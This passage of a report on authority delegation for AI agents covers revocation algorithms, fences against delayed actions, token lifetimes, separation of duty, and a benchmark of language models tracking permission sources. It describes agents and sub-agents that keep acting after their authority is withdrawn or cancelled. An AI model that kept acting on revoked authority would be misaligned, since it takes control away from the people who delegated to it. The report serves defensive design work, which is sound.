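VERA's perfect score is unsurprising because its own definition determines which results count as correct. The simpler methods' failure rate is more informative, but Liu and colleagues designed the workflows themselves, and 13 of the 25 combinations contained a shared agent. Shared agents may be less common in real systems.

When several delegations are revoked at once, the software should remove all the revoked edges first and then calculate the result once. Suppose Alice cancels A1's loan to A3 just as Carol cancels hers. Neither cancellation alone removes A3's authority, because the other loan remains. Software that calculates each result separately and then combines them will therefore leave A3 active without any authority. In tests on random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of the combinations sampled.

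A service can check VERA's result without asking a central authority. It receives a signed, unrevoked chain for every agent that keeps its authority, and a signed list of incoming delegations for every agent that loses it. The list prevents anyone from hiding Carol's delegation to make A3 appear to have lost its authority. Checking the evidence took about half a second with 2,000 agents, but the service does this only when it learns of a revocation, not on every request.

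VERA assumes that any one chain is enough to authorize an agent. If Alice and Carol must both authorize it, as in group delegation, either should be able to stop the agent, so the formula does not apply. VERA also determines only whether A3 still has authority, not whose authority A3 is using for a job already in progress.

### Work that continues after a revocation

Suppose A3 sends the payment software a request to prepare check 1042 for Alice, and the software queues it. Alice then cancels the task, revokes A3's token and sees that its program has stopped. The payment software has already accepted the request, so it may still prepare the check.

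Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, use a similar case to explain why the usual signs of success are not enough:

| What Alice sees | What may continue |
|---|---|
| The system accepted her cancellation | Sub-agents, prepared operations and messages already sent |
| The agent's program stopped | Remote tasks, timers, queued requests and tokens given to others |
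| The server revoked the token | Work already accepted and other tokens derived from it |

For the same reasons, sub-agents can keep running after the agent that started them has stopped. Zhu and Wang cite experiments in which agent frameworks left tasks running after a cancellation or a timeout. Common standards for agent communication treat cancellation as a request and do not guarantee that all the work has stopped.

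Their solution aims for what they call root-scoped quiescence, meaning that one person's withdrawn authority can no longer cause any new protected action. It does not require the whole system to be idle. The process has five main steps:

1. A central ledger ends the current period of Alice's authority and issues nothing more under it.
2. Every service that can carry out a protected action installs a fence, after which it rejects any action that relies on the old authority.
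3. Each service accounts for its remaining tasks, tokens, timers and queued requests. It stops them, records those it accepted before the fence, or moves them to another valid authority.
4. A coordinator matches the messages that services sent with those that others received. Two empty queues do not prove that nothing is in transit between them.
5. A verifier reports that the authority is quiescent, that it is not, or that the evidence is insufficient.

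A timeout never counts as success. If an outside service cannot show what it still has in progress, the result is "indeterminate". Indeterminate results could be common, because an organization loses unilateral control over a system once its agents share an environment with other parties' agents (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*).

Zhu and Wang tested the design in 17 scenarios, all of which ended as expected. The delayed action still went through in two runs that relied on cancellation and in one that ended the old authority without installing fences. It was blocked in two runs with fences and in runs involving a restart and an outdated process. These results support checking authority at the point of action, but the tests did not involve real outside services. A company would still have to persuade its suppliers to install fences.

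Zhu and Wang also address shared agents. The system records every minimal set of people whose authority is enough for the work, and which set the agent is using. For A3, the sets are {Alice} and {Carol}. If both women had to agree, the only set would be {Alice, Carol}. When Alice withdraws, A3 may continue on Carol's authority only after an explicit switch, so that A3 does not keep using Alice's authority unnoticed.

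Under separation of duty, however, the system should not switch a job to another person just because that person has sufficient authority. Suppose A3 is preparing check 1042 for Alice and the system switches the job to Carol. The records will show Carol as the source, although she never asked for the check. A Type-1 constraint would then let Alice approve the check and stop Carol from approving it, even though Carol is the only independent reviewer. The payment software should therefore cancel the job unless Carol asks for it herself.

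### Testing whether language models keep track

An agent that decides for itself what it may still do has to remember where its permissions came from as well as what they are. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a data export using a permission delegated by another agent. Before the export runs, the organization revokes its grant to the delegating agent. The exporting agent must not continue if that was its only source of authority, but it may if the organization also granted it the permission directly. Its permissions before the revocation are the same in both cases, so a list of them isn't enough to decide whether it may continue.

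Choi and colleagues calculate how much information a system must keep to handle every such case. With *N* parties other than the original owner, it needs about *N* bits per permission if nobody can revoke anything. If people can revoke individual grants and the system keeps the others on file, it needs about *N*<sup>2</sup> bits. For 1,000 agents, the requirement rises from 125 bytes to 125 kilobytes per permission. A database can store this easily, but a short summary in a language model's memory may leave out the grant that decides a case.

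To test models, they created pairs of cases with the same current permissions, revocation and question but opposite correct answers. A model had to answer both correctly to get credit for the pair. Four models with publicly available weights each saw 16 pairs:

| Information given to the model | Pairs answered correctly |
|---|---|
| A short extract of past events | 0–2 of 16 |
| The extract and a trusted "allow" or "deny" decision | 15–16 of 16 |

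A short extract may omit the facts needed to tell the two cases apart, so the low scores do not show that the models reasoned badly. The high scores show only that the models nearly always followed a correct decision when they received one.

In a separate test, models updated their own records as events arrived, and a program checked what those records implied. Some records were invalid, and the models also gave wrong answers from records that had passed the checks, so better memory alone would not solve the problem. Alice should therefore not rely on telling A1 that she has withdrawn its authority. The safest arrangement is for ordinary software to store the delegations, decide each request and block any unauthorized action the agent attempts.

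### Short-lived tokens or explicit revocation

A company can withdraw a delegation without sending out a revocation if it issues tokens that expire within minutes and then stops renewing them. Experience with website certificates supports this approach. According to *Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust* (2019), most traditional ways of revoking certificates have delays, unreliable availability or privacy problems.

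Expiry also withdraws authority from abandoned sub-agents. If A1 must renew A3's token every minute and A1 crashes, A3's token expires within about a minute, even if nobody notices the crash.

But an agent can perform many operations within even a short token lifetime. Liu and colleagues suggest planning for *v* × (TTL + *δ*) operations on outdated authority, where *v* is the agent's speed, TTL is the token's lifetime and *δ* is the time a revocation takes to spread. At one operation per second and with a five-second delay, a five-minute token allows up to 305 operations and a 30-second token allows 35. Shorter lifetimes reduce this number but require more frequent renewals, so an outage at the token-issuing server stops every agent sooner.

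Explicit revocation can take effect faster if every service checks for it, but a service that has lost its connection may not receive the revocation in time. Neither method stops a request that a service has already accepted, unless the service checks again before acting.

Most companies would probably do best to use both short-lived tokens and revocation checks. Short-lived tokens can limit the harm from lost connections and forgotten sub-agents, while the payment software looks for revocations before it prepares, approves or sends a check. Each renewal should keep the token's original source. If A3's token from Alice expires and the server replaces it with one from Carol, this has the same effect as switching the job to Carol.

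### Keeping duties separate after a revocation

A revocation can defeat the two-Treasurer rule if it erases the source of a finished step:

1. Alice lends A1 the right to prepare checks, and A1 prepares check 1042.
2. Alice revokes the loan, and the software deletes it.
3. Alice asks to approve the check.
4. The software looks for the person behind A1, finds no current loan and treats A1 as its own source.
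5. A1 and Alice are different parties, so the software allows the approval.

This resembles the evasion in which Alice transfers a role and takes it back, but here even a source-based rule fails. Hagström and colleagues intended a delete to leave no trace of the earlier authorization. That may be acceptable for deciding who has access now, but a separation-of-duty rule depends on what happened earlier. The software must therefore copy the full chain into the audit record when an agent performs a step, and later revocations must not change that copy.

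Local revocations can hide an intermediate agent in the same way. Suppose orchestrator S has sub-agent A4 prepare a check for Alice. Alice then removes S with a local revocation, so A4's authority appears to come directly from her. If another of S's sub-agents then approves the check for Carol, software that reads only the current delegations will not find S in both chains. But the stored chain still includes S, so the rule of separate chains would block the approval.

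The software also has to reconsider any unfinished instance that the revocation affects. What it should do depends on how far the check has progressed when Alice withdraws A1's authority:

| Progress of the check | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Nobody has started | A1 may not prepare it for Alice. Another Treasurer can make a new request and becomes its source. |
| The preparation is in a queue | The payment software cancels it and confirms this before anyone tries again, so that the company does not pay twice. |
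| A1 has prepared it | Alice remains the source, so neither she nor her agents may approve it. |
| Carol has approved it, but nobody has sent it | The company holds the check if Alice revoked because of an error or abuse. |
| The company has sent it | The record stays unchanged, and the company investigates if necessary. |

The reason for the revocation also matters for finished work. If Alice no longer needs A1, Carol can approve a check it has already prepared. If A1 relied on a forged invoice, somebody should prepare the check again from the original documents. The software should therefore record who revoked the delegation, when, and why.

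Even a company with mutually exclusive roles needs the new check. Suppose A1 prepares a bank check using Alice's Preparer role, and an administrator then moves her to Approver. She never has both roles at once, so a static rule would let her approve it. The new check would stop her because the stored source shows that she was already involved.

The new check should also show whether anyone can still finish the work. If Alice and Carol are the only Treasurers and Carol loses her role after A1 prepares a payment on Alice's behalf, nobody may approve it. This is the workflow satisfaction problem again, with the finished step fixed and only the approval left to assign. The calculation is small enough to run after every revocation, so the company can appoint another Treasurer before the payment is due.
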